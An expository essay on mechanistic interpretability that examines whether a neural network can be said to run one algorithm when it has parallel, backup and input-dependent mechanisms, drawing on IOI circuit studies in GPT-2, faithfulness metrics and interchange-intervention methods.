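# Redundant, backup and input-dependent mechanisms: can one neural network be said to run one algorithm?

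## What it means to name a network's algorithm, and how a network can have several

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design a network's training, but the training itself sets the millions or billions of numbers that do the computing, and nobody can read a method directly off those numbers. Researchers therefore work backwards from the finished network, somewhat as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. They usually hope to find an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a person can follow and that describes how the network computes its answer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another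 practical goal such as controlling it.

A network often has more than one method for doing a task. It may have two mechanisms that do the same job side by side, a mechanism that does little until researchers disable another, or different mechanisms for different inputs. Saying that a network does a task by a particular method assumes there is only one. When there are several, it is unclear what "the network runs algorithm A" means, and even less clear what it would mean for two networks to run the same algorithm.

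### Heads, blocks, circuits and ablation

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. The stream begins as a code for the token. Components in each layer then read from the stream and add their results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original code and everything earlier layers have written.

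The components are attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes how strongly to "attend" to that position and to each earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small network of neurons that processes each token's stream separately. At the end, the transformer converts the stream at the last token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability of coming next.

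The attention heads in a layer run independently, and the layer adds their outputs together. A network can therefore use several paths for one task. Two heads can promote the same answer at the same time, and a head in a later layer can add to or cancel an earlier head's output.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, meaning they remove those components' contributions, and check whether the behaviour survives. The crudest ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components rely on the average value of their inputs. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set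 of reference inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the reference set, so the choice of set determines what is removed. A more targeted method is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another chosen input.

A circuit is a set of network parts and the connections between them, while an algorithm is a description of what those parts accomplish. Two different sets of attention heads might carry out the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, draw on earlier work by Méloux and colleagues to describe the relation as many-to-many, meaning that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can support several algorithmic interpretations.

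### The indirect object task

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the network has to continue "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They measured performance by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since these sentences can also continue with words like "the" or "his". The logit difference avoids this problem by comparing only the two names.

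A short procedure solves the task:

1. Find the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Spot the name that occurs twice, and discard it.
3. Copy the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues matched groups of heads to these steps. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and signal that the name is repeated. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary". The full circuit has 26 heads and reproduces most of the behaviour, but it fails the hardest tests.

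Naming the algorithm is informative because it lets us predict where the network should go wrong. If the method depends on one name occurring twice, a sentence in which both names occur twice should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Mentioning John again instead, which left Mary as the only unrepeated name, lowered the rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such examples without looking inside the network, so the test supports the algorithm without showing that the circuit analysis was needed to find it.

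### Parallel mechanisms, backups and input-dependent routes

Even this tidy example contains mechanisms that work in parallel on the same input. GPT-2 small detects the repeated name with both Duplicate Token Heads and induction heads. The induction heads locate the earlier "John" by attending to the token right after it. The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid, and the position signal matters more, though both matter.

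Parallel mechanisms need not duplicate one another. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes how language models recall facts through several mechanisms, each too weak to produce the right answer alone, whose contributions add up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it also uses a shortcut alongside these two steps. The evidence for the two-step path is strong for this prompt because the answer became Sacramento when the researchers swapped the internal representation of Texas for that of California. However, their account of the whole computation comes from a simplified replacement model, and they say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

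A backup is a component that contributes little in the intact network and more once researchers remove another component. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the name in the IOI task mainly when the regular Name Mover Heads are gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that these heads are responding to damage and attributes their behavior to a coupling already present in the intact network.

A toy pair shows how hard it can be to tell parallel components and backups apart. Take two components, P and Q, each able to supply the right answer without the other, and let the network succeed if at least one of them does. (Wang and colleagues use a pair like this, two identical sub-circuits joined by a logical OR.) Now build the pair in two versions. In the parallel version both components always supply the answer. In the backup version P always supplies it, and Q does so only when P's contribution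 is missing. Writing 1 for a component that supplies the answer and 0 for one that does not gives this table:

| Removed | Parallel version: P, Q | Behaviour | Backup version: P, Q | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 1 | intact | 1, 0 | intact |
| P | 0, 1 | intact | 0, 1 | intact |
| Q | 1, 0 | intact | 1, 0 | intact |
| P and Q | 0, 0 | destroyed | 0, 0 | destroyed |

The two "behaviour" columns are identical. Removing either component alone leaves the behaviour unchanged and removing both destroys it, so an experimenter who looks only at the network's answers cannot tell the versions apart. The versions differ only in the top row, which shows what Q does when the network is intact.

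Anyone who ablates components one at a time will conclude that neither P nor Q matters. For such OR-like structures, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the reverse experiment, which runs the network on a corrupted input where it fails and restores one component's value from a successful run. In the parallel version, restoring either component brings the answer back, so the test finds both. In the backup version it finds only P, because Q's value in the successful run was 0 and there is nothing to restore. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a general form of this limitation. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results on every single-component measurement in the intact network, and only removing P first distinguishes them.

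The same pair shows how a circuit can pass its test and still leave something out. If we keep P and ablate the rest, the behaviour survives, so P alone looks like the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore add a requirement of completeness, which is that the circuit and the full network should still perform alike when the same parts are removed from both. If P is removed from both, the circuit has nothing left, while the network still answers through Q. They want Q in the explanation because the network uses both sub-circuits. That is true of the parallel version. In the backup version, the intact network does not use Q, but a circuit must still include Q to pass the completeness test.

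Trained networks come close to the toy example. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the strongest head in a transformer's second layer reached about 98% accuracy on the task with the layer's other heads switched off, and those weaker heads together reached about 98% with the strongest head switched off. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would favour perfectly redundant parts, and suggest that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers look at a narrow slice of the training text. Two heads that seem interchangeable on IOI sentences may do different work on other text.

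In the remaining kind of multiplicity, the route, meaning the chain of components through which the network computes an answer, varies with the input. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model could retrieve "Ann" by identifying that "pie" is in the second clause and looking up the name there, by searching for the clause that contains "pie", or by following a direct pointer to "Ann" that it computed earlier. The researchers built pairs of prompts on which, after an interchange intervention, each mechanism would produce a different answer. In lists of 20 clauses, the position-based mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the other two accounted for much of the rest. This case is therefore both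 parallel and input-dependent. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's IOI circuits also split into two groups according to the order of the names. However, a difference between circuits does not prove that they use different methods. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits for common and rare tokens that looked different but could each perform the other's function.

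### Comparing two networks

The claim that two networks run the same algorithm has a clear meaning if each network runs only one. But suppose A and B are two methods for the same task, and researchers test the networks on 100 prompts. In network 1, A's components supply 60% of the logit difference on every prompt and B's supply the other 40%. In network 2, A's components supply all of the logit difference on 60 prompts and B's supply all of it on the other 40. A's average share is 60% in both networks. If researchers remove A's components and nothing compensates, network 1 keeps a reduced margin on all 100 prompts, while network 2 fails on 60 and performs as before on the rest. A third network uses A on every prompt and holds B as a dormant backup, so it works like a network that contains only A until someone ablates A. Even with all these facts, we need a rule for turning shares into a verdict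 of "same" or "different".

Whether two networks run the same algorithm matters first because it affects whether findings about one apply to the other. Sun and Toneva note that interpreting a large model takes a lot of resources, so a small model known to run the same algorithm could stand in for it. The broader hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits is called universality. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020, in a passage quoted in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), that if the strongest form of universality held, researchers could catalogue features across models in a sort of periodic table. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) objects that the field has never settled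 which kind of structure should be universal, or at what level of abstraction.

Findings on IOI vary between models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and found heads that did not fit the Name Mover description, though later work cited by Sun and Toneva concluded that the two models use the same circuit. The differences are larger between model families. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating a set of heads that attend to the previous token lowered a Pythia model's performance on IOI by 82 percentage points, whereas the corresponding ablation did no harm in a model called OLMo. In the Pythia model, ablating the heads that looked like Name Movers improved performance by 7 points. A researcher who looked for GPT-2's circuit by matching attention patterns would therefore have identified the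 wrong heads.

Whether a network runs one algorithm or several also affects whether an explanation of it holds on new inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that interchange interventions support claims only about the kinds of prompt that researchers tested. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, trace part of the problem to the usual workflow, which averages each connection's importance over a whole dataset and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. They extracted a circuit from the language model Qwen2.5-7B using prompts that ask about the first item in a list. The circuit scored 0.93 on such prompts, where 1 means that it matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than a model with the whole circuit ablated. The same circuit scored 0.27 on prompts about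 the eighth item.

There are four ways to supply the missing rule. The first is to name each network by its main route, the one that carries the largest share of the behaviour, and compare the names. The second is to use coverage, the fraction of inputs on which a proposed algorithm describes the network well enough. The third is to compare whole mixtures, including each algorithm's share and how the shares change with the input. The fourth is to compare the networks directly, without naming their algorithms. These methods differ on whether a dormant backup is part of the algorithm, whether different inputs really take different routes or only seem to, and whether parallel copies of a method count as one algorithm or several.

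## Naming a network by its main route

Papers in this field refer to "the IOI circuit" and "the induction circuit" in the singular. Bayat Makou and colleagues criticise this habit because it assumes each task has one stable circuit to find. The habit suggests a simple rule that a network's algorithm is the one its main route runs, whatever side routes or backups it has. By this rule, two networks run the same algorithm if their main routes do.

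Hardly anyone defends this rule as a thesis. It comes in with the usual procedure for finding circuits, of which *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent example. The study looks for the circuits behind the concept of animacy (roughly, whether something is alive) in four language models. It ranks connections with EAP-IG, a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients, which is cheaper than ablating connections one at a time. The researchers then run the model on an altered prompt, restore the circuit's connections to the values they had on the original prompt, and compute

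faithfulness = (m_restored − m_altered) / (m_original − m_altered),

where m is the logit difference in each run. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone brings back the whole effect. They enlarge the circuit until its average reaches at least 85%, and stop there. Whatever does the remaining 15% drops out, and so may a component that duplicates work the circuit already does.

Researchers also use faithfulness to compare circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, argues against judging circuits only by how many connections they share. These comparisons therefore depend heavily on how good the faithfulness score is.

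### Why the main route might be enough

The closest thing to a defence of the rule is the general view in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in the data. A full inventory of what every component does on every input compresses nothing. Other sciences also idealise. For example, calculations of where a thrown ball will land usually ignore air resistance and usually give a useful answer. Wang and colleagues' three-line procedure for the IOI task was enough to predict which sentences would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes.

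Some side routes may also be artifacts of the search for circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a copying task from five language models in the Pythia family, using five sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were, and repeated each extraction three times. In the largest model, two extractions from the same set of prompts shared only about 39% of their combined connections. Of the connections found for just one set of prompts, only 1–2% appeared in all three repeats. The connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. If these results are typical, much of what a main-route description leaves out is an artifact of the search. But a description can also leave out too much. The connections common to all five sets recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, and the figure fell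 as the models grew.

Naming by the main route also sorts networks into groups that don't overlap. If networks 1 and 2 have the same name, and so do 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 do too. A looser rule might count two networks as the same when an algorithm's shares in them are within 20 percentage points of each other. If algorithm A's share is 50%, 65% and 80% in three networks, that rule counts the second as the same as the first and the third, but the first and third as different.

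*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that how much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose, and distinguishes people who want to intervene crudely on a model from people who want guarantees about its performance. I think this is the best argument for naming a network by its main route, and it also shows where that rule stops working.

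Knowing the route that carries 90% of a behaviour may be enough to weaken it, but a guarantee about the behaviour also requires knowing what carries the other 10%. This is particularly true if other routes produce the whole behaviour on one input in ten, rather than a small part of it on every input.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads includes more than the main route. To score it, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, taking the averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which left no repeated name for the algorithm to discard. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the full network and about 3.10 for the circuit. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of the total, so the circuit reached 87% of the network's performance, a measure called its faithfulness.

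Completeness becomes a number in the same notation. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues could only sample them. They tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers, and the scores stayed small. Then they ran a greedy search, which adds heads to K one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. It found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). These subsets mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no clear interpretation. So there are ways of damaging both the circuit and the network after which one behaves almost nothing like the other.

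The minimality test checks that a circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, there must be some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, removing the head as well changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Researchers can choose the other set freely, so a backup head can also pass if they remove the heads it stands in for.

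Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit of 13 heads as a baseline. It leaves out the backups and the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which is better than the full circuit's. Adding the other 13 heads lowered the logit difference, probably because they include the negative heads.

The smaller circuit does worse on completeness. Removing the Name Mover Heads from the full network reduces its logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads take over the copying. The smaller circuit lacks these backups, like P without Q in the toy pair, so removing its Name Mover Heads leaves nothing to copy the name. Yet the greedy search found similarly large mismatches for both circuits, so the larger one is better but still incomplete.

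Both circuits support the same three-step algorithm, so a defender of the main-route rule could still use the 13-head circuit to name it. But faithfulness does not always pick out a *main* route. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses circuits as combinations of logic gates. At an OR gate, the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one of the alternatives, and either will do. The choice can depend on the order of the search, or on the random starting values when a method learns which connections to keep. Two researchers could then extract different "main routes" from the same network, though neither route contributes more than the other.

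Chen and colleagues also test completeness by removing the whole circuit from the network and checking that performance collapses. Other researchers had already adopted this test because sampling subsets is unreliable. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) scores a similar test numerically. Its kill score reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every component under study. The kill score is a better check on a main-route claim than faithfulness, because it measures how much the network loses without the circuit, whereas faithfulness measures how much the circuit can do alone. A circuit with high faithfulness and a low kill score is one sufficient route among others.

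### What happened to the 87%

The faithfulness score reported for the IOI circuit in 2022 depends on the details of the ablation, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed by rescoring the circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did. Scores fell when they replaced activations with values from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Prompts in which the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary ... John gave") scored higher than prompts in which it comes second.

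The score depends even on how many sentences are averaged. An online post, also titled *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reports that about four sentences were enough to reproduce the 87%, and that the score rose with more. Its tentative explanation is that a noisy average pushes the network towards particular wrong names, whereas a smoother one only removes information.

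The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit with the second.

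An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 on half the prompts and 7.12 on the other half would average 3.56 and have a perfect faithfulness gap of zero, while matching the network on no prompt. The real circuit is less extreme, but Miller and colleagues found a wide spread between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that it matches the network on average but not on many single examples. Some of those outliers may come from the formula. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt on which the error score was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and around 80 for a larger circuit, although adding connections should reduce the error. The paper suggests that the formula's denominator was probably close to zero.

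Miller and colleagues argue that, on some of the choices, none of these ways of scoring is simply correct. They write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so by this test the connection does not belong. The "right" circuit therefore depends on the ablation even when the program is fully known. Similarly, zero ablation of GPT-2 small tests for the machinery that decides to output a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that decision in place and tests only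 for the choice between names.

Later work has found the same fragility elsewhere. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiments, preserving all the outputs of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected connections, raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores at least rank circuits correctly. It ran four automated search methods 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new prompts, and how often this happened depended on the type of intervention, even though the circuits stayed the same. Some researchers now report several scores instead of one. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) measures whether a circuit's score stays stable when the prompt is altered in different ways, and compares the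 circuits that the same method finds from different samples.

### Three problems that better measurement would not solve

Suppose that we could measure every route's share exactly. The rule would still give odd verdicts in three kinds of case.

Suppose algorithm A supplies 55% of the behaviour in network 1, 45% in network 2 and 95% in network 3, and algorithm B supplies the rest. If each network is named after its main route, networks 1 and 2 get different names although A's share differs by only 10 points between them, while networks 1 and 3 get the same name despite a 40-point difference.

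Any cut-off can give nearly identical cases different labels, and we accept this for pass marks in exams. A cut-off is tolerable when few cases fall near it and measurement error is small compared with most cases' distance from it. Neither condition is guaranteed here, because the choice of ablation can change a score a lot. One repair is to name a network after an algorithm only when that algorithm supplies at least, say, 80% of the behaviour, and to call the rest mixed. Networks at 79% and 81% would still get different labels, but calling them "mixed" and "A" is less misleading than calling them "B" and "A". Researchers also used thresholds to sort networks trained on modular addition into two types, Clock and Pizza.

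A route's share of the total can exceed 100% when some components oppose the answer. If one route adds 5 to the logit difference, another adds 1 and opposing heads subtract 2.44, the total is 3.56, and the first route's share is about 140%.

**Majorities taken stage by stage.** Suppose that a task has three stages, and that the network has two ways of doing each, which we can label 1 and 0. The inputs fall into three equal groups:

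| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group Z | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At each stage, two thirds of the inputs use option 1, so a researcher who works out the main option stage by stage reports the route (1, 1, 1), but no input takes that route. The inputs are split evenly among three other routes, so no route has a majority.

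This is close to how researchers build circuits. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, one step at a time, and judged connections by their effect averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Testing the finished circuit as a whole offers some protection. If we kept only the option 1 components in the example, every group would lose a stage it needs, and the circuit should fail everywhere unless something compensated. If we kept both options at each stage, the circuit would work on every input but would no longer identify a single route.

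An input leaves the full majority route if it takes the minority option at any stage, so the share of inputs on that route is at least 100% minus the sum of the stages' minority shares. In the example, this lower bound is 100 − 33⅓ − 33⅓ − 33⅓ = 0. If three stages each have a 90% majority, at least 70% of inputs take the full majority route. To guarantee that most inputs take it, three stages with equal majorities each need a majority above about 83%. With ten stages, the lower bound is 0% even if each has a 90% majority.

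Suppose that algorithm A supplies 80% of the behaviour on one type of prompt and 30% on another. If a fraction p of the test prompts are of the first type, A's average share is 30% + 50% × p. That share is 55% when p is 50%, and 45% when p is 30%. A supplies more than half of the behaviour only when p is above 40%, so the choice of test prompts can change which algorithm counts as the main one, even though the network is the same. Two laboratories that sample prompts differently could therefore give the same network different names, or give two different networks the same name.

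Something like this happens in trained models. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments with lists of clauses, the main mechanism depends on whether the researcher asks about clauses near the ends of the list or in the middle. The evidence for IOI is weaker. Rai and colleagues extracted circuits from GPT-2 using one order of names and scored them on both orders, where 1 is a perfect match. The circuit found on prompts with the repeated name second scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the repeated name first. The circuit found on prompts with the repeated name first scored −0.25 when it came second and 0.12 when it came first. Neither circuit is good enough to name a main route, but both scored more than 0.3 higher when the repeated name came first, which is the same direction that Miller and colleagues found.

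### Uses of the rule that survive

Naming a network by its main route works when researchers have measured whole routes and found that one has a large majority, by a margin greater than the variation caused by reasonable changes to the prompts and the ablation. On the evidence above, a 55% share is too small, but a 95% share might be enough.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task is a fairly good case for naming a network by its main route. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. In the four larger models, every circuit alone recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find it. Removing the circuit cut accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases across all five models, and to at most 0.44% in the others, so no backup rescued the behaviour. In the familiar copying method, one head marks what came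 before each word and another uses that to find the earlier sequence. The connections behind this method were 85–100% common to all five sets of prompts. For this task, it seems fair to name these models by that method. However, in the largest model, circuits found on common words reached only 72% accuracy on rarer ones, and under zero ablation the accuracy of the larger models' circuits fell to near chance.

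For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, naming the steps is safer than naming the heads. The smaller and larger circuits differ in which heads they include, and removing the Name Movers barely affects the answer, but both circuits find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. There is decent support for the claim that GPT-2 small mostly completes sentences like those in Wang and colleagues' 15 templates by discarding the repeated name. The phrase "GPT-2's algorithm for IOI" also covers untested sentences and the network's behaviour after damage, and a main-route score gives little evidence about either.

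## Naming a network by how many inputs an algorithm explains

Coverage counts the inputs on which an algorithm describes a network to a stated standard. On this view, the network runs the algorithm to the extent given by that fraction of inputs, which must be stated. The main-route rule instead averages over inputs.

In both networks from the introduction, A supplies 60% of the logit difference on average. One network uses A alone on 60 prompts out of 100, so A's coverage is 60%. In the other, A supplies 60% of the logit difference on every prompt. A's coverage there is 0% if A must supply at least 80% of the logit difference, and 100% if A only has to reach the right answer unaided. The figure depends heavily on the standard, but coverage differs between the two networks under either one.

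The crudest way to count the inputs an algorithm explains is to check, for each input, whether a circuit gives the same output as the full network. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that agreement on one input is very weak evidence that the underlying algorithms are alike, because different functions can give the same output for that input. For example, doubling and squaring both turn 2 into 4. Most work on coverage therefore also tests what happens inside the network.

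### Swapping internal values

An interchange intervention tests whether a location in the network holds the quantity that the algorithm assigns to it. For example, an algorithm might compute 1 + 2 + 3 by adding the first two numbers and then the third. To test whether a network does this and stores the first sum at location L, we run it on 1 + 2 + 3 (the base input) but overwrite L with the value it takes on 4 + 9 + 5 (the source input). If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the stored 3 becomes 13 and the answer should be 13 + 3 = 16. If L holds only the first number, the answer will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it holds the sum of the last two, the answer will be 1 + 14 = 15.

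*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 + 6, where the algorithm predicts 12 after the swap. This pair is a poor test because each number goes up by 3, so swapping the sum of any two gives 12. A single successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Suppose a network sums three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two first. It does so on a = (1, 2, 3) and b = (4, 9, 5), but on c = (2, 6, 8) it adds the last two first and stores that sum in the same place.

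| Source | Base | Algorithm predicts | Network answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | 16 | 16 |
| a | b | 8 | 8 |
| c | a | 11 | 17 |
| a | c | 11 | 5 |
| c | b | 13 | 19 |
| b | c | 21 | 15 |

The hypothesis is right about two of the three inputs, but only two of the six swaps succeed, so the IIA is 33%. The IIA is lower because it counts pairs, and every pair that includes the badly described input fails. If an algorithm describes a fraction c of a large set of inputs, and every swap involving any other input fails, the IIA is about c². For example, 80% coverage gives an IIA of about 64%.

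### The largest subset with a perfect fit

Geiger and colleagues looked for the inputs that a candidate algorithm explains. They applied the swapping method from a 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts to natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from a generated dataset full of quantifiers and negations, such as "every" and "not". The candidate algorithm works up a tree, finding the relation between matching words, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. A classifier built on the language model BERT answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly, and an LSTM, an older type of network, answered 46% correctly.

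For each step of the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They then drew a graph with one point per example and joined two points if the swap succeeded in both directions. The algorithm fits perfectly on any clique, which is a set of points that are all joined to each other. Coverage is the size of the largest clique as a share of the 1,000 examples. BERT had a sizeable clique for almost every step, while the LSTM's were much smaller. The researchers restrict their account of BERT to the inputs inside the clique.

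The procedure's safeguard against uninformative swaps looks weak. Many swaps don't change the answer the algorithm predicts. If the first two numbers have the same total in both inputs, for instance, a network whose output the swap doesn't affect will pass. The researchers called a pair impactful if the algorithm predicts a changed answer, but a clique needed only one impactful pair to count, so most swaps in a large clique could in principle be uninformative.

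The perfect-fit standard is also very strict. Suppose 1,000 inputs fall into ten groups of 100, and swaps fail only between members of the same group. About 90% of swaps succeed, but a perfect subset can contain only one member of each group, so the largest has ten inputs, or 1% coverage. The example is contrived, but it shows that IIA can be high even when the largest perfect subset is tiny.

### Combining partial algorithms

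Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, judged the earlier test too rigid, since one failed swap breaks a perfect fit. They also doubted that an IIA of 70% means much on its own, because it could come from a mostly correct description or a thoroughly misleading one. Their alternative can assign different algorithms to different inputs, and the researcher chooses how good the fit must be.

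Their main example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned until it added three numbers X, Y and Z perfectly. Each number runs from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They wrote down seven simple models of what a layer might hold at a given moment:

- one of the three numbers on its own (X, Y or Z), with no adding done yet;
- one of the three partial sums (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z), with the remaining number still to add;
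- the total, X + Y + Z.

The last is the trivial model. It describes no step between the input and the output, so any network that gets the answer right fits it.

To find where a layer might hold each quantity, Pîslar and colleagues trained a linear map to pick out up to 256 directions in the layer's residual stream on which swaps worked best. Up to layer 4, the models with separate numbers fitted well. By layer 11, only the model with the total did. The fit changed gradually in the layers between, where no partial model fitted perfectly but X + Y did better than the other partial sums. They attribute this to GPT-2 reading from left to right, so that it can look back at X while processing Y but cannot yet see Z. The Z model also did well in these layers, which is compatible with the X + Y result because a network that has added X and Y must still keep Z somewhere.

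A combined model assigns inputs to different simple models. In their illustration, inputs with X up to 3 go to the X + Y model, inputs with X from 4 to 6 go to Y + Z, and the rest go to the trivial model. They define the strength of a combined model as

strength = 1 − (inputs given to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

In the illustration, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have X above 6, so the strength is 60%. Strength is the same measure as coverage, with IIA as the standard of fit. It trades off against fit, because using one detailed model for every input makes a strong claim that will probably fail on some of them, whereas the trivial model fits every input perfectly but explains nothing.

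Their search for a good division of the inputs is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead:

1. For each simple model, swap every pair of inputs in both directions. Score the pair 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by their total score. Add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average pair score stays at or above a chosen threshold.
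3. Keep the simple model with the largest group, set those inputs aside and repeat with the rest.
4. Give whatever is left to the trivial model.

A worked example has eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4. One model accounts for a group of five inputs, whose ten pairs score 4.5 in total, an average of 0.45. A second model has no successful swaps among the remaining three, so the strength is 5/8, or 62.5%. The search is greedy, so a different division of the inputs might cover more of them, which makes the reported strength a lower limit.

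The scores also leave out swaps between inputs in different groups, which make up about half of all pairs when there are two groups of equal size. The scores therefore don't test whether the network keeps two methods separate, as the combined model does.

### What the combined models covered

For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues examined layer 7. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations of models covered more inputs than any of their parts, and the combination of all the models covered the most. This advantage disappeared at 0.8.

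In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, the single models in one comparison covered at most half of the inputs with a perfect fit, while a combined model covered 48 (75%). Another combined model covered 56 (88%), while its parts covered less than half. At a threshold of 0.8, every model, single or combined, covered all 64 inputs.

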